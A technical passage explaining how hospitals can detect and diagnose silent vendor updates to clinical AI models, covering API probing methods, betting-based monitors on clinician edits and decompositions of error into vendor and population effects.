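A correction for a vendor's model can go out of date even if the patients don't change. At the hospital whose readmission rate fell from 20% to 12% in a pure prevalence shift, the vendor's current model, version A, still predicts the old risks. The hospital therefore adds −0.606 to the log odds of every prediction, so when version A gives 30%, the nurses see the correct risk of 19%.

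The vendor then replaces version A with version B, which is already well calibrated for the hospital's current patients. A patient with a true risk of 30% now gets 30% from the model. The hospital's software still adds −0.606, so the nurses again see 19%, which is now too low. The table shows the effect at four levels of risk.

| True risk, as predicted by version B | Risk shown after the old correction | Should a nurse call? | Does a nurse call? |
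|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7% | No | No |
| 20% | 12% | Yes | No |
| 30% | 19% | Yes | No |
| 35% | 23% | Yes | Yes |

A nurse now calls patients only when their true risk reaches about 31%, instead of 20%. The vendor could truthfully say that version B is better calibrated than version A, even though patients would be worse off with it.

The mistake is to treat the correction as a fact about the patients. The right correction is the difference between the true log odds and the model's log odds:

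$$a=\text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid x)-\text{logit}\,f(x)$$

The correction a model needs depends on both the population and the model version. Even closely related models can need different corrections. On the same Boston patients, the expected calibration error (ECE) for death was 0.29 for MedJev and 0.43 for the general model it was built from.

Prompts can go out of date in the same way. Brown and colleagues added five similar patients, with their outcomes, to each prompt that asked about transfer to intensive care. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.219 to 0.152, but GPT-3.5's worsened from 0.060 to 0.078. Examples that improve one version's predictions may worsen another's, and a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next. If the hospital doesn't notice the change to version B, it will learn of the error only from patients' outcomes, more than a month later.

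## Detecting a change made by the vendor

A hospital can resend a stored note to the system and learn within a day, without waiting for outcomes, that the vendor has replaced version A with version B. If the system used to return 22% for that note and now returns 12%, a change in the patients can't explain the difference, because the note is the same.

The hospital compares the old model's output $f_0(x)$ with the new model's output $f_1(x)$ for the same input $x$, so a shift in the patient population does not affect the comparison. The whole input has to stay the same, including the hospital's own prompt, the retrieved records and the date if the software inserts one. Answers can also vary from run to run, so one different answer is weak evidence of a change. The hospital needs several answers from each period, and it has to collect the first set before the change because the old version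 may be unavailable afterwards.

### What a vendor can change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons a model's output might change while its name stays the same. The provider may train the model further, edit its system prompt or move it to different chips. It may quantize the model (store the weights with fewer digits) to save money, or switch to a smaller model at busy times. Some changes are unauthorised. Three times in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

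Other changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Among customers who used the same model through other companies' clouds, the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

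Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable word from the model's options. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Occasional tests would probably have missed it too. With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, a hospital that sent one test request an hour would have had only an 18% chance of reaching one at least once in a day. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to a wrong server tended to be sent there again. One clinician could therefore get a run of poor answers while all the hospital's test requests got normal ones.

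A vendor can also change the product around a model without changing the model's API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool in March and April 2026 to three such changes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour. A new system prompt instruction limited the length of answers and lowered the score by 3% on an evaluation that Anthropic ran only after the complaints. Anyone testing the same models directly through the API would have seen no difference.

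### Asking the same questions again

The obvious test is to ask a model the same questions at two times and compare the scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date. OpenAI offered the versions openly under different dates, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behavior but isn't evidence of secret changes.

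GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in the June version. That version had mostly stopped reasoning step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called nearly every number composite, and half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, so its accuracy was near 50%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The change on medical questions looked smaller. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, while up to 4.0% went from wrong to right. A hospital that tracked only the score would see a drop of about four points and miss that about one in eight answers had changed.

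A change in output format can also cause failures. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, because the June version added text around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed that text, 70% of the June programs were correct, compared with 52% of the March ones. A hospital's software could fail in the same way if it was built to read a bare number and received a sentence.

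Scoring requires questions with known answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid this by comparing only the wording. They collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference, such as the same API at an earlier date, and ten more from the API today. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates

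$$D=\bar k_{\text{old,old}}+\bar k_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}}$$

where each $\bar k$ is an average similarity between answers to the same prompt. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as closely as it resembles another old one, and $D$ is close to zero.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes in that experiment were quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). The test could also detect extra training on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Training for one purpose tends to change a model's answers on other subjects too, so test prompts need not resemble the hospital's own task.

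"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 commercial endpoints, each an address at which one provider serves one model. All were supposed to serve Llama models with the weights Meta had published, but 11 gave a different distribution of answers from those weights. Different answers are not always worse. On programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between the endpoints and the published weights.

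### Tracking log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the test to almost nothing. They send a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply. Some APIs return, along with that token, the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, which contain far more information than the token alone. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, because servers process each request together with others and may use different chips. The method therefore compares averages:

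$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the earlier and later replies, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear. If a token is missing from a reply's list, it takes the lowest value on that list. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.10 on one day and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.40 on the next. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, so their mean, $S$, is 0.19.

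A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. Software pools the replies from both days, then repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates $S$. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.19 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and something in the system has probably changed.

To compare this with other methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made some by training a model for 1 to 512 extra steps, others by deleting a fraction of its weights, and the rest by adding random noise. In the table, the AUROC is the probability that an altered model gives a larger test statistic than an unaltered one. The costs are for sending every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

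| Method | What it sends | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, for one token of output | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens each | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall advantage of log-probability tracking over algebra questions is uncertain, though it is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and model equality testing required half. All the methods had difficulty detecting light training through an adapter, which changes the weights much less than ordinary training. The cost difference matters most to someone monitoring hundreds of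 endpoints. A hospital that depends on one or two models could afford any of the three.

The researchers then checked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint per year | Total years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
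| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these changes were real. The researchers wrote to some providers about the earlier cases. Fireworks and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. False alarms are probably few, because the rule for counting a change was strict. $S$ had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of 2.7. This strict rule also excludes most small changes from the count.

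The differences between providers are less certain than they look. OpenAI had no detected changes in 6.9 years of observation, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which many hospitals don't use. Azure is closer to hospital practice, since Stanford Medicine Children's Health built its chatbot on Azure with OpenAI's models. One of Azure's two suspected changes affected OpenAI's GPT-4o.

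The main obstacle is limited API access. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Border inputs

A second method needs only the text of the reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model has two equally likely first tokens.

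These prompts work because of the temperature setting. Suppose two tokens are far ahead of all others, and the first leads the second by a score of $d$. At temperature $T$, the formula given earlier for two possible answers gives the first token a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

If the tokens are tied, $d$ is 0 and the model chooses each half the time. Suppose an update raises $d$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting this would take a huge number of replies. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of replies is enough. If the first token had already led by 2 before the update, the model at this lower temperature would have chosen it almost every time both before and after, and the replies would not show the change.

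The general result concerns how much one reply reveals about a small change. In the two-token case, when an update changes the lead by a small amount $\delta$, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{\delta^2}{T^2}\,p(1-p)$$

When a prompt's tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter as $T$ falls, so the ratio grows without limit. For any other prompt, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio goes to zero.

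Exact ties between token scores should almost never happen, but computers round the scores, and small variations between servers decide which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Software finds border inputs, the prompts that produce these near ties, by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get different replies. It then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check collects three more replies per prompt and measures how far the proportions of each reply differ from those in the reference.

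Using several prompts prevents many false alarms. Even with an exact tie, three replies to one prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, which would look as if the tie had broken. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about 0.1%.

In tests on altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log-probability tracking still performed slightly better than both.

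The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. They chose endpoints with an average price of no more than $0.50 per million tokens, so this figure may not hold for the more expensive models that some hospitals use. The search failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Many current models reason before they answer, so this problem could become common.

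For the live monitoring, the researchers checked an earlier set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name. Border inputs for one model are mostly useless for another, so the search for them has to start again after a swap like this.

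### What a one-token probe misses

None of these tests identifies what changed, because new server software, a quantized copy and a retrained model can all break a tie or shift a log-probability. The tests also can't show whether patients are affected. A reply to the letter "x", for example, doesn't show whether the system now underestimates the risk of readmission. The most sensitive tests raise the most alarms about changes that don't matter clinically, and a hospital couldn't keep investigating every alarm fully for long. It makes more sense to respond to an alarm by rerunning stored clinical cases.

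A model can change without the probes detecting it. A provider could shorten long answers by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token. A fault that affects only long inputs would not show up with a one-letter prompt, and the patients with the longest records are often the sickest. Probes sent to the API would also miss changes made outside it, like those to Claude Code's default settings. A provider could in principle recognise the probes and answer them from an old copy of the model, though the researchers point out that being caught would harm it more than an undisclosed update would.

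Many hospitals can't send such probes. When the model is part of a records system, a clinician can press a button to summarise a chart, but nobody at the hospital can send the model a one-letter prompt or see a log-probability. The hospital can look for changes only in the product's output on real patients.

### Betting on live notes

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this situation. It works like a gambler who bets, note after note, that the notes have changed.

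Before each note arrives, the software uses the earlier ones to choose a scoring rule $g_t$, which should give high scores to notes written after the suspected change. When note $X_t$ arrives, the return on the bet is its score minus the average score of a calibration set, which consists of $m$ notes $Z_i$ from before the change:

$$r_t=g_t(X_t)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_t(Z_i)$$

If nothing has changed, new notes score the same as calibration notes on average, so no betting rule makes a profit on average. The software can therefore revise its rule after every note and still control false alarms. Most older monitors control false alarms only if someone fixes the rule in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows how a vendor's next update will alter the notes.

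Nobody knows when the change will come either, so the game adds a new dollar at each note. The total wealth is

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet and is 0.5 in the experiments. The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches a chosen level, say 300. While nothing changes, the wealth grows on average only by the dollar that each note adds, so the average run length is at least 300 notes. If a change then gives every new note a return of 0.3, each note multiplies the wealth by 1.15, and the total passes 300 after 27 notes even if it starts from zero.

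Strictly, the guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, but in simulations 30 notes were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. With 10 notes, the average fell short only when the target was 10,000.

The speed of detection depends on how the scoring rule represents a note. One version converts each note into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. It estimates when the change most likely happened and fits a logistic regression to separate the notes before that point from those after it. Another version has a language model list the key phrases in each note. Software groups the phrases and finds the groups that have become more or less common. The language model turns these groups into yes-or-no questions, or "concepts", and the answers replace the embedding. An ensemble averages the wealth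 of the two versions.

The concept version works best when one identifiable thing changes. In a test on restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share of reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambience from 52% to 88%. The concept version found the right question and raised the alarm soonest, even ahead of a fixed monitor whose rule the researchers had written with ambience in mind. The fixed monitor was slower because their written description matched the real reviews poorly.

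### The scribe update at UCSF

The researchers also tried the method on an AI scribe in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The vendor updated the scribe's model on 25 February 2026 to improve it for rheumatology, but disclosed no details beyond the date. The data were the clinicians' edits, meaning every word they deleted, inserted or replaced between the scribe's draft of a patient's history and the signed note. The study had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it. Each test drew 100 notes from the earlier period to represent the old stream, followed by 150 from the later period.

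All the detectors that revised their rules detected the change substantially faster than the monitors with fixed rules. The ensemble and the embedding version were the fastest. The concept version was slower, probably because the update restructured and shortened the whole draft. A change that broad shifts an embedding a lot but is hard to capture with a few questions.

But staff could read the concept version's findings, and UCSF's AI operations team found them more useful for deciding what to do. Based on one of the concept version's questions, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material, such as introductory sentences, fell from 93% to 60%. Edits that removed redundant content also became less common. Many rheumatologists independently described the same improvements: better structure, less unnecessary information and more precise details about medication.

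Less reassuringly, the share of notes in which clinicians corrected or improved the diagnostic information rose from 38% to 59%. The new drafts may have contained more diagnostic errors, or clinicians may have spent more time on the substance because they no longer had to delete padding. A hospital couldn't tell which from the edits alone and would have to compare some drafts with what the patients said.

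The monitor needed 30 notes for calibration and another 75 before it placed its first bet. For a small department with five notes a day, that is three weeks of data from the old version. At that rate, an average run length of 300 notes would mean about one false alarm every two months, and a longer run length would delay the detection of real changes.

UCSF knew the date of the update. Without that date, an alarm would have shown only that the edits had changed, which could also happen because of the patients or the clinicians. For example, Zhou and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can make edits rarer while the drafts stay the same. The study also had no comparison group, such as a department whose scribe received no update, so knowing the date does not prove that the update caused every difference.

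A repeated probe rules out a change in patients as the cause because the input is identical each time. Live notes come from different patients before and after the alarm, so a change in patients could be the cause. The same alarm could go off if a rheumatologist who edited heavily retired, or if a new clinic began sending patients with longer and more complicated histories.

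## Telling a vendor change from a population change

When an alarm goes off on live notes, the hospital can find the cause by comparing the old and new systems on patients from both the old and new populations. Let $R(f,P)$ be the error rate of system $f$ on patients from population $P$. As before, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the old and new systems, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the old and new populations.

### Four error rates

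In this invented example, a vendor's model reads each patient's record and classifies the patient as taking a blood thinner or not. Clinicians can find the right answer in the chart, and the error rate is the share of patients the model classifies wrongly.

| | Old patients ($P_0$) | Current patients ($P_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system ($f_0$) | 8% | 11% |
| New system ($f_1$) | 6% | 14% |

The hospital used to see 8% wrong answers and now sees 14%, a rise of 6 points. One way to divide the rise is to change the population first and then the model, by adding and subtracting $R(f_0,P_1)$:

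$$\underbrace{R(f_0,P_1)-R(f_0,P_0)}_{\text{population: }11-8=3}+\underbrace{R(f_1,P_1)-R(f_0,P_1)}_{\text{model: }14-11=3}=6$$

Changing the model first, by adding and subtracting $R(f_1,P_0)$ instead, gives a different answer:

$$\underbrace{R(f_1,P_0)-R(f_0,P_0)}_{\text{model: }6-8=-2}+\underbrace{R(f_1,P_1)-R(f_1,P_0)}_{\text{population: }14-6=8}=6$$

Both are correct. They differ because the update's effect depends on the patients: it removes 2 points of error for the old patients and adds 3 for the current ones. The gap between those effects is the interaction:

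$$R(f_1,P_1)-R(f_0,P_1)-R(f_1,P_0)+R(f_0,P_0)=14-11-6+8=5$$

This could easily happen. Suppose the old patients all had short records, and the hospital then took over a clinic whose patients have long ones. Half of the current patients now come from that clinic.

| | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 8% | 14% |
| New system | 6% | 22% |

The update improved answers on short records but made them much worse on long ones. On a stored reference set drawn from the earlier patient population, the error rate would fall from 8% to 6%, so the vendor could truthfully report an improvement. But current patients are worse off than if the hospital had kept the old system.

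The relevant split depends on the decision. A hospital considering going back to the old version should compare the two versions on current patients. Going back would lower the error rate from 14% to 11%, but not to 8%, because the old version also does worse on long records.

Some analysts average each change's effect over the two orders, which gives its Shapley value. Here that assigns 5.5 points to the population and 0.5 to the update. The update then looks almost harmless, although returning to the old version would prevent 3 errors per 100 current patients. Reporting all four error rates is safer.

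The interaction also depends on the measure. In the earlier readmission example, an update halved the predicted odds in the same month that home care halved the true odds. The calibration intercept is 0 for the old system on the old patients, −0.69 for the old system on the new patients, 0.69 for the new system on the old patients, and 0 for the new system on the new patients. The two effects add up on this scale, so the interaction is zero and the order makes no difference.

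### Where the four numbers come from

| Error rate | Data the hospital needs | When it can collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, old patients | Logged answers and confirmed right answers | Before either change |
| New system, old patients | Stored inputs with confirmed answers, rerun on the new version | Any time while the new version is in service |
| New system, current patients | Live answers and confirmed right answers | After both changes |
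| Old system, current patients | Current inputs, sent to the old version | Only while the old version still runs |

The last row is the hardest to fill, but a hospital can fill it if the vendor offers a pinned version, which is a named model version that the vendor commits to serving unchanged until a stated date. An overlap period, when both versions are available, also lets the hospital do a shadow run, in which it runs the second version on live cases without showing the output to clinicians. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk clinical uses because they show a model's accuracy and safety without exposing patients to its mistakes.

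The computing for a shadow run is cheap. Stanford's ChatEHR costs an average of $0.16 per query, so a second answer for 1,000 patients would cost about $160. Checking the answers costs more, but a shadow run reduces the checking because both versions see the same patients. When the versions agree on a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, which doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. Reviewers can therefore measure that difference by checking only the disagreements, where exactly one version is right.

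Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 90 of 1,000 current patients. Clinicians check those 90 charts and find that the old version was right in 60 and the new version in 30. The new version makes 30 more errors, or 3 percentage points more, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 points. Comparing two separate groups of 1,000 patients would mean checking 2,000 charts and give a wider interval, from about 0 to 6 points. To estimate each version's error rate, clinicians would also have to check a sample of the cases where the versions agree.

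Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose tracking the rate of disagreement between consecutive versions:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

They define $g_t(x)$ as the type of response that version $t$ gives to request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. As they point out, the statistic therefore misses changes in what an answer says. A hospital can apply the same formula to the answers themselves, and it doesn't need confirmed correct answers to do this. The result limits how far apart the versions' error rates can be, but it doesn't show which version is better. If two versions disagree on 9% of patients, their error rates differ by at most 9 percentage points.

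Abbas and colleagues also recommend testing each update on a fixed set of cases and a set drawn from recent, shifted data. In the blood-thinner example, the fixed set would show the improvement and the recent set would show the harm.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend comparing the old and new versions on sealed cases that nobody used during development. Graders should not know which version produced each answer. A sealed set stops being independent once its results guide revisions. If someone rewrites the prompt to fix the reference cases that failed, a better score on those cases is weak evidence that the system will do better on other patients.

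*Test Before You Deploy* adds that the hospital should run each case several times and store the results with the prompt and model versions. Without those labels, nobody can later tell which of the four error rates a result belongs to.

### What remains after the vendor retires the old version

If the hospital didn't run the old version on current patients before losing access to it, it has only three of the four error rates (8%, 6% and 14%). It can still calculate the model-first split, in which the update removes 2 points and the population adds 8. But those 8 points combine the population's 3-point effect on the old system with the 5-point interaction. The three known rates would be the same if the old version had a 16% error rate on current patients, but in that case the update would have reduced errors in both populations.

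Existing logs may already show how the old model performed on the new mix of patients. For example, if a clinic joined in March and the vendor updated the model in May, April's logs contain this information. If both changes happened at the same time, the logs have no such record.

If the vendor and population changes happened together, the hospital can try to estimate the old system's error rate on current patients by reweighting. It recalculates the error rate from the old system's logged answers, giving more weight to earlier patients who resemble current ones. This requires that the same inputs still imply the same right answer and that every kind of current patient also appeared before the changes. The example fails the second condition because none of the earlier patients had long records. Even if 50 of 1,000 had, the estimate of about 11% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage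 points either way.

The hospital can still learn something from the new version alone. That version gets 6% wrong on both the stored cases and current patients with short records, so the rise is confined to long records. The hospital could then try shortening the input, but it wouldn't know whether the old version had handled long records better.

These calculations require the complete stored inputs. A hospital that stored only the model's answers can't calculate the new version's error rate on old patients, so it can't tell how much of the total rise in errors came from the vendor's change and how much from the change in patients.

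### Stanford's reruns

Stanford already does part of this. Its ChatEHR system runs seven "automations", fixed combinations of prompts and code that each do one task, such as finding inpatients who may qualify for hospice care. Shah and colleagues describe building a reference set of cases for each new automation. Each case contains a patient identifier, the record used in the first tests, the prompt and the answer clinicians agreed on. The team reruns the set whenever a vendor updates or withdraws a model, and uses the results to help decide whether to update or replace the automation's model.

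Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gave one reason for these reruns in a talk shortly after GPT-5 came out. He said some of the older models his team used were due to lose support within a couple of months, so the team had to decide whether to switch.

The reference set in his example has 100 patients, which is enough to catch a serious failure. But in the blood-thinner example, errors would fall only from 8 to 6, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases, an update that corrected 40 wrong answers and made 20 correct ones wrong would show an improvement of 2 points, give or take 1.5.

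Rerunning the model on stored cases tests only the model. To test the data as well, Stanford's team periodically re-extracts some reference patients' records and compares the new copy with the stored one. The patients are the same, so a difference suggests that the retrieval software has failed or the documentation has changed. Some differences are harmless, such as a late laboratory result. The hospital can measure how much the others affect the model's output by running the same model version on both copies.

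Re-extracting old notes, however, can't detect the effect of a new note format. If the hospital introduces a new template this month, last year's notes keep their old format, so only new records show the template's effect.

The team also adds clinicians' verdicts on live output to the reference sets to keep the sets current. Each case needs a date, because mixing old and new patients in one set would make it harder to compare populations. The verdicts may also be a skewed sample. If clinicians see only the patients an automation has flagged, their verdicts don't cover the patients it missed.

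### Broken data that looks like different patients

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of separating data faults from real population changes, using a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Customers who listen less are more likely to cancel. But a fault in linking two tables can also record zero activity for a customer who still listens every day, and the model then receives the same input as if that customer had stopped listening.

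The aim was to estimate the model's current performance without waiting to see who cancelled. One method, importance weighting, assumes the customers have changed and gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. Another, optimal transport, assumes only the recorded values have changed. It matches current records to past ones and keeps the past outcomes. The table shows the average error in estimating the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

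| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming different customers | Assuming faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong or both changes happened, the method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

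One solution is to reproduce the data fault and the change in customers separately, using past cases with known outcomes. If a field is now missing for 60% of customers, software deletes that field from 60% of past records and reruns the model. To account for real changes in the customers, the software reweights the past cases using only variables that the fault could not have affected. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates of both current performance and how much a repair would help.

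A hospital could do the same with its reference set. For example, when the Mayo Clinic's model stopped receiving troponin results, the team could have deleted those results from stored records and rerun the model to see how much harm the fault was doing. But the deletions have to match the real fault, and the hospital has to assume that patients who look alike on the unaffected variables are otherwise the same as before.

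### Dividing up the population's share

If the data are sound and the error rate of a fixed system still rises, the hospital will want to know whether it is seeing different patients or whether the same inputs now mean something else. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE for this. Let $r_0(x)$ be the system's average error on old patients with input $x$, and let $r_1(x)$ be the same for current patients. These two can be compared only for kinds of patients that occur in both populations, so the method constructs a shared distribution $S$. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ as the densities of the inputs in the two populations, $S$ has a density proportional to

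$$\frac{p_0(x)\,p_1(x)}{p_0(x)+p_1(x)}$$

This is large where both populations have many patients and near zero where either has almost none. The change in error then splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}R(f,P_1)-R(f,P_0)=\;&E_S[r_0]-E_{P_0}[r_0]\\&+E_S[r_1-r_0]\\&+E_{P_1}[r_1]-E_S[r_1]\end{aligned}$$

The change in error has three parts. The first is large when familiar but difficult patients become more common. The second measures concept shift, because the inputs are the same and only the error has changed. The third is large when the system does badly on patients who were rare or absent before.

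An analyst can avoid estimating the densities by training a second model to predict from the inputs whether a patient belongs to the old or the current population. Patients the model cannot confidently assign to either one are the kind found in both, and they get the most weight.

The parts suggest different remedies, as the paper's census examples show. One model predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Much of the loss fell into the second part because Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education as an input, and education differs between the two states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained another model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on all ages, most of the loss fell into the third part. New data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

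For the blood-thinner system, the two populations share only patients with short records. The new version has a 6% error rate on those patients in both periods, so the first two parts of the rise in its error rate are zero and the third accounts for all 8 points. The hospital needs to improve how the system handles long records, and nothing suggests that the meaning of short ones has changed.

The formula requires both sets of errors to come from the same version of the system. If the hospital missed an update, it would compare the old version's errors on old patients with the new version's errors on current ones. The error on short records would then seem to fall from 8% to 6%, and the hospital would calculate a concept shift of −2 points. An update that made answers worse would look like a positive concept shift, and the hospital might start looking for a change in disease or treatment.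 It should therefore rule out a vendor change first, using the probes described earlier or a rerun of stored cases.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, go down to individual variables. They divide the inputs into baseline variables $W$, such as age and sex, and other variables $Z$, such as diagnoses. They then replace the old distribution with the new one in three steps:

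$$p(W)\;\rightarrow\;p(Z\mid W)\;\rightarrow\;p(Y\mid W,Z)$$

The change in error at each step is that step's contribution. For the last two steps, the method also scores each variable in $Z$ by how well a shift in that variable alone explains which patients' predictions got worse. The score resembles the $R^2$ of a regression.

Researchers tested this on readmission prediction at a large safety-net hospital. The model used four demographic variables and 16 diagnoses and was trained on the general patient population. It was 70% accurate for those patients but only 53% accurate for patients with heart failure, with 3,750 patients in each group. The drop came mainly from covariate shift.

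Comparing averages would have helped little, because nearly every variable differed significantly between the groups. Two diagnoses stood out in the decomposition: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians could explain this, because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The data were too few to show which diagnosis mattered more.

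This case compared two groups of patients, not two time periods. The arithmetic is the same for a change over time, but the case doesn't show how well the method would explain gradual drift.

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) examines a different quantity, the change in error on the old patients when a version trained on newer data replaces the current model. In the notation used here, that change is $R(f_1,P_0)-R(f_0,P_0)$, which is −2 points in the example. TRACE calculates an upper limit on the size of this change by adding four terms: one for each model's overfitting, one for how far apart the two models' outputs are, and one for how far the new data are from the old.

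In an image test, the researchers started with a model trained on photographs and evaluated 20 versions adapted to sketches as possible replacements. A score based on TRACE ranked the versions almost in order of the harm they did on photographs, with a correlation of 0.94. At one threshold, the score separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but a simple baseline that used the model's confidence reached 0.98.

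| Method | What it explains | Known answers needed | Overlap between populations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISDE | Why one fixed system does worse on new patients | For both populations | Some; it measures concept shift only on shared kinds of patients | Text needs a numerical summary |
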